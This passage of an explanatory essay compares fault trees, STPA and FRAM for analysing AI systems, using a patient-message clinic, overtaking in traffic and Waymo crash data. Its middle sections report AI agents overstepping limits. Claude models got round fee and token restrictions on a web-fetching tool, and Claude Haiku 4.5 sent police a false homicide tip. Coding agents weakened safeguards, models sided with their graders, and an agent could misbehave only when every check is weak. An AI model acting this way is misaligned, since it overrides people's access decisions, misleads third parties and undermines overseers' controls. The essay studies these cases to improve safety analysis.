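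Their description only partly fits current agents. An agent adapts during a run as it reads the result of each command, but most deployed models keep the same parameters until the developer releases an update. Much of the variation in agents' behavior therefore doesn't come from learning during deployment.

Ale and colleagues conclude that organisations should reduce variability as far as they can. They compare safety to cooking in a Michelin-starred restaurant, where improvisation may produce a new recipe but customers expect the dish to taste the same every time.

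For a language model, this advice is too general. Suppose an agent solves a coding problem in 25% of attempts, and automated tests reliably identify correct solutions. Four independent attempts would produce at least one correct solution 68% of the time, and the failed attempts would use only computing time. Without random variation, all four attempts would be the same.

The same arithmetic applies to unsanctioned actions in the AISI test. If they occur in 21% of runs, the chance of at least one such run in four is 61%. Random variation is useful when someone can check the results before they take effect, but dangerous when the attempt itself can do damage.

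### What makes a workaround safe

In Hollnagel's account, FRAM also assumes that people intend to bring about an acceptable outcome. This is a fair assumption for most nurses and programmers, but it is less clearly true of an AI agent, which may pursue an outcome that is acceptable only by the standards of its assigned task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions that the company had not intended on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, models got past limits on a web-fetching tool and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Anthropic says that the real-world impact was minimal and that these cases were much less severe than the security incidents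 it reported in July and September.

These workarounds closely resemble behaviour that Safety-II values in people. A nurse who borrows a dressing from the next ward because the supply cupboard is locked also gets round a restriction to finish a job. Ale and colleagues accept that some rule-bending is necessary, since work slows down badly when employees protest by following every regulation to the letter. They also point out that coping can contribute to a disaster. Before the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, airlines considered it routine to divert aircraft to small airfields, deal with controllers who spoke limited English, and take off in poor visibility.

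Workarounds differ in whether the restriction they avoid is deliberate. In the earlier example of the busy Friday, nobody had decided that the check report should be late, so nobody would have objected if a reviewer had run the tests on their own computer. A fee, however, is set by someone entitled to decide who gets the data, and an agent that gets round it overrules that person.

An obstacle can be hard to tell from a boundary. A refused request might mean that a server is overloaded or that the agent isn't allowed in. An agent that can't tell should stop and ask, or find another route it clearly has permission to use.

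Another case in the report shows that compliance with the written rules is not a sufficient test either. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent the police a message about having seen someone who matched the description, although the page did not contain one.

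Instructions for any job leave things out, and people fill the gaps with a lot of unwritten knowledge. For example, a temporary worker asked to test web forms would not need to be told not to invent evidence in a murder case.

The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not pass it on for investigation. If investigators judged the model's action only by its consequences, they would have to call it harmless, even though the model did nothing to prevent harm.

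A workaround is safer if someone else can see it and stop it. The hospital secretary who phoned doctors about unusual treatment plans left the decision with them. An agent that reports a fee and asks whether to pay it or look elsewhere does much the same. This is also close to what Woods calls graceful extensibility, because a unit that has reached its limit asks a neighbouring unit for help.

Answering agents' questions takes staff time, as Waymo's backlog in San Francisco showed. If a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day and stop to ask a question in 5% of them, staff receive 500 questions a day. At 30 an hour, answering them takes almost 17 working hours. If the company doesn't provide those hours, staff will probably start approving requests without reading them.

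When work depends on bending a rule, Ale and colleagues want the organisation that discovers this to change the design, change the rule or enforce it. If it does nothing, people get used to the deviation, as they do when a white storage tank rusts until brown seems normal. Anthropic responded with enforcement by turning off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In some cases it could also change the design, for instance by buying access to data that its agents often need.

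Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses more serious incidents that Anthropic and AISI had reported in July and August. Anthropic attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem is especially awkward for FRAM's assumption about motives, because an agent can do its best under imperfect conditions and still cause harm by pursuing too narrow a task.

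### Agents that work against their safeguards

In a FRAM analysis, variations combine because of circumstances, such as a deadline falling on the same afternoon as a long queue. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that the method does not cover an agent that deliberately optimises against the controls on it.

Suppose an agent's work passes through three safeguards, each of which works poorly 10% of the time, independently of the others. An accidental error then has about a 0.1% chance of occurring when all three are weak and meeting no effective check. But if an agent could tell when all three were weak, and misbehaved only then, its misbehavior would never meet an effective check. An analyst who studied everyday work would still arrive at 0.1%, which would not help predict what this agent could do.

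A model can end up behaving this way without starting with a plan. In reinforcement learning, it makes many varied attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 earns a high score through a shortcut that the grader fails to detect, and each round of training doubles the odds of that shortcut. After ten rounds, about half of all attempts will use it. The shortcut began as random variation, which FRAM can describe, but training has made it a learned behavior that exploits the grader's weakness.

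There is some evidence that training pushes models towards pleasing their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

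Safety training might weaken a model's tendency to side with a grader, and that tendency differs from working against a safeguard. But if a monitor's verdict counts towards the score, a model that seeks a high score has a reason to satisfy the monitor, whether or not its work is safe. The results therefore make it harder to assume that variation in an agent's behaviour is not aimed at getting past safeguards.

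It can be hard to tell from an outcome which kind of agent produced it. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI report of 20 October about two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In general, either a careless edit or a model that had learned to prefer weak checks could weaken a safeguard. In a FRAM model, both would appear as imprecise output from the same function. Better code review might be enough for carelessness, but a model with the learned preference might have to be retrained or withdrawn.

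If an agent might behave strategically, an analyst can still use FRAM to study the people who work with it and how their checks vary. For the agent itself, the analyst should assume the most harmful output its permissions allow, rather than its typical output. To identify that output, the analyst needs a worst-case method such as STPA, which gives no weight to the agent's record of good behaviour.

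## The same AI system analysed with a fault tree, STPA and FRAM

Analysing the same system with both a worst-case method and a study of everyday work makes it easier to see what each contributes. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 patient messages a day. A language model drafts a reply to each one, and a nurse reviews the draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. All the numbers for this clinic are illustrative.

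Several large US health systems already use tools like this. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of them. In three live trials, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts, so the invented clinic relies on its model more heavily than those sites did. In a 2024 simulation, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 made-up messages from cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. Current models probably do better, but the example needs only a small share of harmful drafts.

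### The fault tree

The top event is "a reply harms a patient". Below it is an AND gate with two events: the model writes a harmful draft, and the nurse misses it. If 2% of drafts are harmful and the nurse misses 5% of those, then

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

so 0.1% of replies do harm, or one a day.

The accuracy of the fault tree's estimate depends heavily on where the 5% miss rate came from. Suppose the clinic planted wrong doses and misspelt drug names in some drafts and counted how many the nurses missed. The drafts that would hurt someone may look quite different. If they read so fluently that nurses miss 40% of them, the clinic sends eight harmful replies a day rather than the one estimated with the fault tree.

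The fluency of AI text is some cause for worry. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which found that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one".

A miss rate of 40% is also plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced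 ones. The review describes a further increase in trust due to fluent text as plausible, but reports finding no direct test of this.

A fault tree can use a 40% miss rate as easily as a 5% one. The analyst could also split the branch in two, with one part for clumsy drafts and one for fluent ones. If the model writes ten clumsy harmful drafts a day, of which nurses miss 5%, and ten fluent ones, of which they miss 40%, the clinic sends 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 harmful replies a day. But someone has to suspect that fluent errors are harder to catch and then measure how much harder, and drawing an AND gate doesn't prompt anyone to do either.

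Once the clinic has good numbers, the tree is very useful for deciding what to fix. The clinic could prevent six of its eight harmful replies a day by cutting the nurses' miss rate from 40% to 10%, or by cutting the share of harmful drafts from 2% to 0.5%. The manager can then compare the cost of each.

### STPA

The nurse is the controller in the main control loop. The nurse can approve, edit or discard a draft, and these commands act on the system that drafts and sends the replies. The feedback is the draft, the patient's record and anything the patient writes back. A manager above the nurse sets staffing and review rules, and sees daily counts of replies and corrections. The loss is injury to a patient, and the hazard is that a patient has unsafe advice from the clinic.

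One unsafe control action is the nurse approving a harmful draft. The fault tree already contains this event, but STPA requires the analyst to explain it.

Suppose a patient writes that one calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight. The draft is kind and clear about resting and raising the leg, but it doesn't mention that the patient may have a blood clot and should see a doctor the same day. After hundreds of drafts that explained things well, the nurse wrongly believes that the model is also good at judging urgency. The nurse therefore checks only for errors in what the draft says, finds none, and approves it without noticing that the warning is missing.

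Omissions like this do occur. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* reports nurses' corrections to drafts for people having immunotherapy for bladder cancer. Of 188 drafts, 39 gave too little advice about when to seek further help and 26 left out warning signs, while only 11 explained the pathology wrongly.

The analyst then asks why the nurse's belief stays wrong. In this clinic, nurses never learn what happened to the patients they wrote to, so a missed warning does nothing to correct that belief. This suggests two safety requirements. The clinic should tell nurses when a patient needs emergency care soon after a reply, and the software should list any urgent symptoms from the patient's message beside the draft reply.

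Another unsafe control action is that the nurse approves a draft before a new test result arrives. A patient asks whether to keep taking a blood pressure tablet, and the draft says yes, which agrees with the record at 10:00. The nurse approves it at 10:40. At 11:00 the laboratory reports a dangerously high potassium level, which that tablet can cause. The draft and the approval were both reasonable given the information available at the time. An analyst might have included this event in the fault tree, but STPA requires the analyst to consider whether each command could come too early. The remedy is to hold a reply while a relevant test is pending.

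### FRAM

A FRAM analyst would start by interviewing the nurses about an ordinary day. The model could have five foreground functions.

| Function | Output and where it goes | Ordinary variability |
|---|---|---|
| To collect messages | Messages, an input to drafting; the number waiting, which limits the time for review | 800 to 1,300 messages a day |
| To update the model | The current version, a resource for drafting | A new version every few months, usually slightly better |
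| To draft replies | Drafts, an input to review | 1.5% to 2.5% harmful; some clumsy, some polished |
| To review and send replies | Sent replies; corrections, an input to judging the drafts | A full check against the patient's record, or a quick read |
| To judge which drafts need care | The nurses' expectations, a control on review | More trusting as good drafts accumulate |

Background functions supply the patients' records and the nurses' shifts, and another background function, "to follow the advice", receives the sent replies.

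Suppose the nurses together have 50 hours a day for reviewing. A full check takes three minutes and misses 5% of harmful drafts. A quick read takes one minute and misses half of them. On a day with 1,000 messages, the nurses have just enough time to check every draft fully, and they do so. On a day with 1,250 messages, they have to read 375 of the drafts quickly.

The interviews would show how the nurses choose those 375 drafts. Nurses new to the system pick replies about appointments and paperwork, which are never harmful in this example. More experienced nurses pick the drafts that read best, because they have learned that a well-written draft is usually right. This is true of the current version. On a day with 1,250 messages, only two of the 25 harmful drafts are among the 375 best written.

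Then the supplier updates the AI model. The share of harmful drafts falls from 2% to 1.6%, but the new version's drafts are well written even when they are wrong. Of the 20 harmful drafts on a busy day, 16 are now among the 375 best written. The table gives the results for every combination of the three changes. Each combination is an instantiation of the FRAM model.

| Situation | Harmful drafts a day | Harmful replies sent a day |
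|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, cautious nurses, old version | 20 | 1.0 |
| Busy day only | 25 | 1.25 |
| Trusting nurses only | 20 | 1.0 |
| New version only | 16 | 0.8 |
| Busy day and trusting nurses | 25 | 2.15 |
| Busy day and new version | 20 | 1.0 |
| Trusting nurses and new version | 16 | 0.8 |
| All three | 20 | 8.2 |

The separate effects of the three changes add up to about one harmful reply a day. Together the changes produce eight, because the busy day forces the nurses to read some drafts quickly, they choose the ones they trust, and the update has introduced many errors into those drafts. This is functional resonance in Hollnagel's sense. The volume is within its usual range, the nurses' rule of thumb comes from accurate experience, and the new version is better than the old one on average.

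The clinic would also have trouble noticing. Nurses catch about 12 harmful drafts on a day when all three changes coincide, compared with 19 on an ordinary day with the old version. A manager who counts corrections would probably conclude that the new version was much better. The nurses might conclude the same and trust it more, since their expectations depend partly on how often they have to correct drafts.

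A FRAM model would not normally contain these calculations, and the numbers here were chosen to make the effect clear. A real analysis would more likely end with a diagram and a warning that the nurses' rule for quick reading depends on a property of the model that an update could change. That warning would still be useful because it leads to a remedy that needs no extra staff. If nurses read only the administrative replies quickly, the busy day after the update produces one harmful reply instead of eight. The clinic could also check every draft fully for a week after each update.

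However, this FRAM model does not capture the problem with the potassium result. It treats the patients' records as a constant background, so nothing in it represents a result that arrives 20 minutes after the reply is sent. The analyst could make "to report test results" a foreground function, but would first have to suspect that its timing mattered.

### The methods point by point

| | Fault tree | STPA | FRAM |
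|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | An event that happens or doesn't | A command and its feedback | An activity and its couplings |
| Change over time | Absent from a basic tree; analysts can add it | A possible reason why a command becomes unsafe | Part of each function's variability |
| Need for a failure | Needs an unwanted event and the faults behind it | Needs a loss to prevent, but no component has to fail | Needs neither |
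| Output | Combinations of events, ranked by probability | Unsafe commands, their causes and safety requirements | Combinations of variability to monitor, damp or encourage |
| Data needed | A probability for each event | Who controls what, and with what information | Accounts and observation of everyday work |
| Effort | Low for a small tree if the data exist | Moderate to high | High, mostly because of the fieldwork |
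| Probabilities | Built in | None in the standard method | None in the standard method; some extensions add scores |

Supporters of fault trees can fairly object that the table describes a rather basic tree. Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct even for dependent events if the second probability is conditional on the first event, here the chance that a nurse misses a draft *given* that it is harmful. Dynamic fault trees add gates for events that matter only when they occur in a certain order. An analyst can also recalculate an ordinary tree every week with new rates.

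The clinic's analyst could therefore put all three changes into a fault tree and calculate the average number of harmful replies sent each day, which FRAM doesn't provide. If a fifth of all days are busy, trusting nurses send 0.2 × 8.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.28 harmful replies a day with the new version and 0.2 × 2.15 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.23 with the old one. The update nearly doubles the number of harmful replies even though it reduces the number of harmful drafts, so the clinic has a good reason to go back to the old version or change how nurses choose what to skim.

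STPA's supporters have a similar reply about gradual change. The STPA chapter of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* has a section on how controls degrade over time. An analyst who wondered why a nurse might approve a harmful draft could list growing trust, a long queue and a recent update as causes in the same loss scenario.

The methods therefore differ more in what they lead an analyst to look for than in what they can represent. The analyst has to know how nurses decide which drafts to skim to find the effect in the table. Any analyst could ask the nurses, but a FRAM analyst has to ask about routine work to build the model, whereas an STPA analyst could draw the whole control structure from the clinic's written procedures.

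FRAM gives the analyst less help than STPA in choosing which situations to examine. If each of the five functions can be in one of three states, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, most of them harmless. STPA starts from losses, so the analyst has a reason to ignore variations that can't lead to one.

### What STPA has already found in AI systems

Two studies suggest that STPA covers much of what people hope to get from FRAM. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The basic steps worked for all three, although the researchers had to adapt them.

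Rismani and colleagues found that one common cause of unsafe control was users misunderstanding how the system worked. In the clinic, this could be a doctor who doesn't understand why the sepsis alarm went off. Testing the alarm model alone could show acceptable accuracy and still miss the danger of a doctor overtrusting or misreading an imperfect alert. They also found causes that work together, such as a gap in the training data combined with a user's misunderstanding.

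They add a kind of loss scenario for AI systems whose abilities change. Retraining, an update or a wider range of uses can make safeguards designed for an earlier version inadequate. The clinic's update fits this description well, so an STPA analyst who followed their guidelines would have had a specific reason to examine it, perhaps a better one than FRAM gives.

Their analysis also shows that the same AI system can occupy different places in the control structure. The sepsis alarm normally informs a doctor's decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alarm, in practice the alarm controls the doctor. Something similar could happen at the clinic if the manager set a target of 30 replies an hour. Nurses who corrected many drafts would miss the target, so most would learn to approve what the model wrote, even if the written rules gave them the authority to reject it.

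*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. In one loss scenario, staff detect that the agent may be sending code outside the company, but they delay the shutdown because the company wants to finish an important project. They believe closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The causes are commercial pressure, a mistaken belief and the security staff's weak position in the organisation, not equipment failure. Critics of older methods say engineers overlook these kinds of cause.

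Mylius compared the results with an earlier published safety argument for the same agent and found causes that the argument had not made explicit. That argument was only a sketch, so the comparison shows little about how STPA would compare with a more thorough argument. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The analysis concerned an imagined deployment, and Mylius recommends a trial on a real one with information from its developers.

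Mylius justifies using a qualitative method by arguing that data on severe AI accidents are scarce and that quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events. This argument is reasonable for an agent that might steal code but less convincing for the clinic, which handles 1,000 messages a day and could measure its nurses' miss rate within weeks.

The effort STPA requires varies a good deal. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. For the insulin system, Rismani and colleagues met researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, they ran eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. A careful STPA can therefore involve as much fieldwork as a FRAM study. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to the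 development and detailed functions of a machine-learning component. The extended version found more hazards, causes and remedies than ordinary STPA, but was more complex and took longer.

Rismani and colleagues also note that STPA has difficulty with joint decisions and with people's influence on one another, because it describes every relationship as control and feedback. In the clinic, an experienced nurse might mention over lunch that the well-written drafts are usually fine. Within a month, that remark could determine how the whole team reads the drafts. Nobody would draw it in a control structure, because it is not a command, but FRAM can represent it as another coupling.

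### Published comparisons of STPA and FRAM

Only a few researchers have applied both STPA and FRAM to one system. The clearest result comes from *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023). Four analysts each used a different method to find the risks in a hypothetical job involving hazardous manual work, and the researchers compared the four lists with a benchmark analysis. STPA did best overall, ahead of FRAM and two other methods. It had the highest hit rate (the share of the benchmark's risks it found), the second-lowest rate of false alarms, and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that accounts for both hits and false alarms.

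This is evidence in STPA's favour, but each method had only one analyst, so the result may reflect the analysts' skill rather than the methods. The University of York's *Practical guidance* on healthcare calls this the "evaluator effect" and says it is impossible to compare methods without confounding factors. Giving both methods to the same person would not solve the problem, because that person would begin the second analysis knowing the results of the first. The scoring also depends on the benchmark, so if FRAM uncovered a real risk that was missing from it, that risk would count as a false alarm.

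Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM*, found less difference between the methods. They applied both to a published model of a shared resource, such as a river, in which users pay fees to the bodies that maintain the canals and roads. One researcher carried out the FRAM analysis and another the STPA, and they discussed their results only after both had finished. The STPA researcher identified three control loops and the ways they could fail. For example, if the bodies invest too little in maintenance, the canals deteriorate and users leave, so there is less money for maintenance. The FRAM researcher considered what would follow if each function, such as political support for using the resource, increased or decreased.

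The two analyses led to similar conclusions about the main problems. Demmer and colleagues were especially interested in delays, which neither method handled automatically. The FRAM analyst had to know beforehand what happens when something is late, and the STPA diagram did not show delays, although an expert should think of them when examining the commands. The researchers decline to rank the methods and consider both hard to validate.

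In both studies the system existed only on paper, so the FRAM analysts had no workers to interview about work-as-done and probably could not have found anything like the nurses' rule for quick reading. Such a comparison mostly measures how well each method organises a written description, which ought to favour STPA.

Studies of real accidents avoid that problem, and Demmer and colleagues summarise three of them. A study of coal mine incidents found that STPA gave a more comprehensive analysis than FRAM, but its less clear diagrams made the results harder to understand. A comparison on a refinery accident concluded that STPA sets out a hierarchy of control, while FRAM allows a broader view of the effects that follow. A third study, of a submarine lost to flooding after a mechanical failure, found that the methods complement each other but differ considerably in detail and scope. However, an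 analyst who already knows how an accident happened has an easier task than one who must predict it.

The comparison closest to AI is *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022), which applied two older methods, HAZOP and FMEA, along with FRAM and STPA to an automatic emergency braking system. According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, all four had advantages and disadvantages. Sun and colleagues judged the methods using a theory of why people accept new technology, so their comparison is better evidence of whether engineers would use a method than of whether it finds the right hazards.

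Fault trees have been tested more directly against STPA, though not against FRAM. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people with little or no experience analysed safety-critical software. STPA scored 21% higher than fault trees for effectiveness but took 28 minutes longer on average. Participants found the two about equally easy to use.

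Some researchers combine the methods instead. Demmer and colleagues describe a study of a railway crossing in which the analysts built a FRAM model and then used STPA to look for hazards in each function. Demmer and colleagues themselves suggest starting with STPA, dealing with the hazards that people can foresee, and then using FRAM to study how the system copes with the rest.

The railway order seems better for the clinic. The STPA analyst needs to know what the nurses believe about the model and how they spend their time on a busy day, and a short FRAM study would show both. STPA could then find the problem with late test results. Once the clinic has measured how many of the model's own fluently written errors its nurses miss, a fault tree could show which remedy prevents the most harm.

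## Human and automated driving compared in a FRAM model, and a test of its predictions

A FRAM analysis usually produces a diagram and some advice, and it can be hard to tell whether either is right. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich modelled how a car overtakes another on a rural road, used the model to compare human drivers with automation, and later tested some of its predictions in a driving simulator.

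*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) compares human and automated driving in a FRAM model. It questions the common argument that self-driving cars would have about 90% fewer crashes because human error causes about 90% of crashes. That argument leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent, which nobody counts. It also assumes that automation will bring no new kinds of crash and that other road users will go on driving as before.

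### How the researchers built the model

In the scenario, a driver in a hurry is stuck behind a car doing 80 km/h on a straight two-lane road with a 100 km/h limit. Another car follows behind, and a line of traffic approaches at 100 km/h. The weather is dry and sunny. The researchers divided the manoeuvre into five stages: following, swerving out, passing, merging back and getting in lane. In one version a person drives the overtaking car, and in the other an automated system drives it without human backup. People drive all the other vehicles in both versions.

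The researchers based the first draft of the model, which described work-as-imagined, on an existing analysis of driving tasks that drew on the UK Highway Code, driving manuals and observations on the road. For work-as-done, ten people drove the scenario in a simulator from the position of each of the four vehicles. They thought aloud on one run. On another, the researchers stopped the simulation five times and asked them what they would do over the next few seconds. Two researchers separately combined the two descriptions and then agreed on a single model, which seven human factors specialists reviewed and corrected over several meetings.

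The finished model has 285 functions and 799 couplings. The researchers studied the variability of 210 of the functions, such as "assess opportunity to overtake safely", and treated the other 75 as constant background.

In the model, the functions are the same whether a person or a machine drives, and only their variability differs. This makes the comparison possible, but it is a strong assumption, because a person looks in the mirror and then back at the road, while a self-driving car can watch both directions at once. Grabbe and colleagues themselves criticise the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's job and leave everything else unchanged. They accept that the model would need new functions once people and automation worked together.

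### Where the variability scores came from

The researchers measured human drivers' performance where they could. Thirty people drove the scenario in the simulator while cameras tracked their eyes. This worked for actions such as keeping in lane, but not for most perception and judgement. For those functions, the researchers asked 30 other drivers what percentage of the time they did each thing too early, on time, too late or not at all, and how precisely they did it. Each driver answered for about half of the functions. People may not notice their own late glances, so these answers could be too flattering, as Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge.

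Little public data on automated driving existed at the time, so 12 specialists, mostly from the German car industry, rated the automation, with six judging each function. Each specialist chose the most likely timing and the most likely precision instead of giving percentages, based on the technology of the day and what they expected in the near future. The researchers then turned the six choices into a distribution.

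This difference in method could distort the comparison. If an automated system misjudges a gap 10% of the time, all six experts should choose "precise" as the most likely result, and the model leaves out the errors. If the system always judges the gap precisely but two of the six experts choose "imprecise", the model treats it as imprecise a third of the time. The automation's scores therefore partly measure how much the experts disagreed.

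### From scores to a ranking

The scoring resembles Patriarca and colleagues' method for runways but uses different numbers. An output scores 1 for timing if it is on time, 2 if too early, 4 if too late and 5 if it never comes. For precision it scores 1, 3 or 5. If drivers correct their steering on time in 90% of cases and too late in 10%, the timing score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If they correct it precisely in 20% of cases and acceptably in 80%, the precision score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. The researchers multiply the two scores to get 3.38 and adjust the result for each coupling, as in the runway method.

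The runway method did not take account of a function's position in the model. Grabbe and colleagues added this with measures from network theory, which treats each function as a point and each coupling as a line. They calculated a weight for each function:

W = 4L + 2A + 2.5E + F + C + 4K + 2.5S + 2.5B.

- L is the number of direct links.
- A covers links within the same vehicle, and E covers links to other vehicles.
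- F covers feedback loops, through which a function's output comes back to affect it.
- C is the variability that accumulates in and around the function.
- K, or Katz centrality, adds up direct and indirect connections, and counts distant ones less.
- S, or closeness, is higher the fewer steps separate the function from others.
- B, or betweenness, is how often the function lies on the shortest path between two others.

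Each measure is relative to the average function, which scores 1 on all of them and so has a weight of 19.5. A function has one weight as a source of variability and another as a receiver. The researchers multiply the variability of each coupling by the source's weight and the receiver's weight, then add up the results over all couplings into and out of a function. They rank the functions by this total and call the sum of the totals the global system variability.

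Grabbe and colleagues chose the numbers in the formula subjectively and say that the weights still need empirical validation. They explain, for instance, that E counts for more than A because affecting another vehicle matters more than affecting one's own, but they had no data to show how much more. Small changes can alter the ranking. For example, a function with twice the average number of links, but average in every other way, has a weight of 23.5. One with 2.5 times the average score for links to other vehicles, and otherwise average, has a weight of 23.25. If E were multiplied by 3 instead of 2.5, the second function would rank higher, with 24.5 against 24. C and K also already include the variability scores, so high variability tends to raise a function's ranking twice.

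### What the ranking showed

The researchers identified 23 "risk functions" for the human driver and 22 for automation. These totals mean little in themselves because they depend on the cut-off. The usual rule is to stop at the first sharp bend in the curve of ranked scores, which would have left only five functions for the human driver. The researchers wanted to examine more, so they used the third bend.

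The contents of the two lists are more informative. Ten functions are on both, including merging back into the lane. The human driver's other risk functions are mostly actions, such as keeping a safe distance, and none of the human driver's 23 is a perception function. Most of the automation's involve perception or judgement, notably observing oncoming traffic. Automation also had higher global variability, with the largest difference in the following stage, where the driver decides whether to overtake. Twenty-five functions were highly variable for automation, compared with five for the human driver. This reverses Hollnagel's default assumption that technology is stable and people vary.

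Grabbe and colleagues checked the model's results for human drivers against German accident research. In one study, 48% of overtaking accidents happened in the passing stage, which also had the highest variability in the model. Among fatal overtaking accidents on rural roads, the most common cause was overtaking despite oncoming traffic (42%), and the third most common was an error in merging back (14%). Both correspond to risk functions in the model. The second most common cause, overtaking when the traffic situation was unclear (19%), does not. Inattention often contributes to accidents, but the model has no function for it. Human perception also carries no notable risk in the model, probably because the model relied too much on drivers' opinions of themselves.

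The researchers advised against fully automating the manoeuvre for the time being and recommended that drivers and automation work together. In the simplest version of their proposal, the person follows and passes, while the automation swerves out, merges and gets back in lane. This would be hard to use because control would switch between them three times in not much longer than the roughly 11 seconds it takes a car at 100 km/h to get from 30 metres behind a car at 80 km/h to 30 metres ahead of it. The researchers preferred to divide the work function by function, with 12% of functions shared, but they admit that this complicated division could confuse drivers, who are usually not well trained.

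### Driverless cars since 2021

The experts were judging the automation of about 2021, when the available evidence was discouraging. An analysis cited in Grabbe's *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety* (2024) found that self-driving cars tested in California between 2014 and 2017 had at least 15 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers.

Driverless taxis now have a very different record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver. The benchmarks come from police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched for vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, regardless of who was at fault.

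A year later, with much more data, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles, up to the end of March. By the end of June, the total for its five cities was about 271 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at 95%, or 55 fewer such crashes. This implies that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about three. Because three is a small count, the long-run average for this distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be 85% fewer than for human drivers.

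Avoiding pedestrians and crossing intersections safely depend heavily on perception and on predicting what others will do. The experts in 2021 considered automation weak at both, so their ratings are a poor guide to today's best systems. Waymo achieved its crash record without a human driver, which also counts strongly against a general recommendation to keep one involved.

It provides much less evidence about overtaking on a rural road, because Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets in the areas it serves. In the 11 seconds that overtaking takes, a car doing 100 km/h and an oncoming car at the same speed together cover about 600 metres. The automated car therefore has to detect traffic at least that far away and judge its speed, which city driving rarely requires. Grabbe's thesis mentions limited sensor range as one of automation's problems.

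Crash rates also exclude some of what a FRAM analyst looks for. For example, Waymo's taxis blocked junctions during the San Francisco blackout, but the resulting jam would not have appeared in these figures unless someone crashed.

### Testing the predictions in a simulator

The Munich group published a test of the model in 2022. Forty people each drove the overtaking car through nine scenarios in a simulator. Three were normal: one with the original conditions, one with a truck in place of the car to be overtaken, and one in fog and rain. Three more repeated these conditions with a lead vehicle that weaved, braked abruptly and accelerated. The other three repeated them with oncoming cars driving at 120 km/h instead of 100, which shortened the gaps between those cars from 10 or 12 seconds to about 8 or 10.

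If the model has a coupling from the altered vehicle's driving to one of the driver's functions, the output of that function should change. If it has none, the output should stay within its normal range. The researchers measured some functions from driving data, such as speed and distance, and asked the drivers to rate the rest after each run. Grabbe (2023), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, sorts the results into four groups:

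- a hit (H), where the model predicted a change and the researchers observed one;
- a miss (M), where they observed a change that the model had not predicted;
- a false alarm (FA), where the model predicted a change that did not occur;
- a correct rejection (CR), where the model predicted no change and none occurred.

The three measures are then

accuracy = (H + CR) / (H + M + FA + CR),

hit rate = H / (H + M),

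correct-rejection rate = CR / (CR + FA).

The hit rate is the share of actual changes that the model predicted. The correct-rejection rate is the share of unchanged functions that it predicted would stay the same. The researchers set 70% as the threshold for sufficient validity because a review of 25 studies had found that accepted levels of agreement ranged from 70% to 88%.

The table gives the results for the 20 drivers who were under no time pressure. The last column, which is not from the researchers, shows the accuracy of a crude rule that predicts every function will always change. It is calculated from counts of hits, misses and other outcomes that fit the researchers' percentages.

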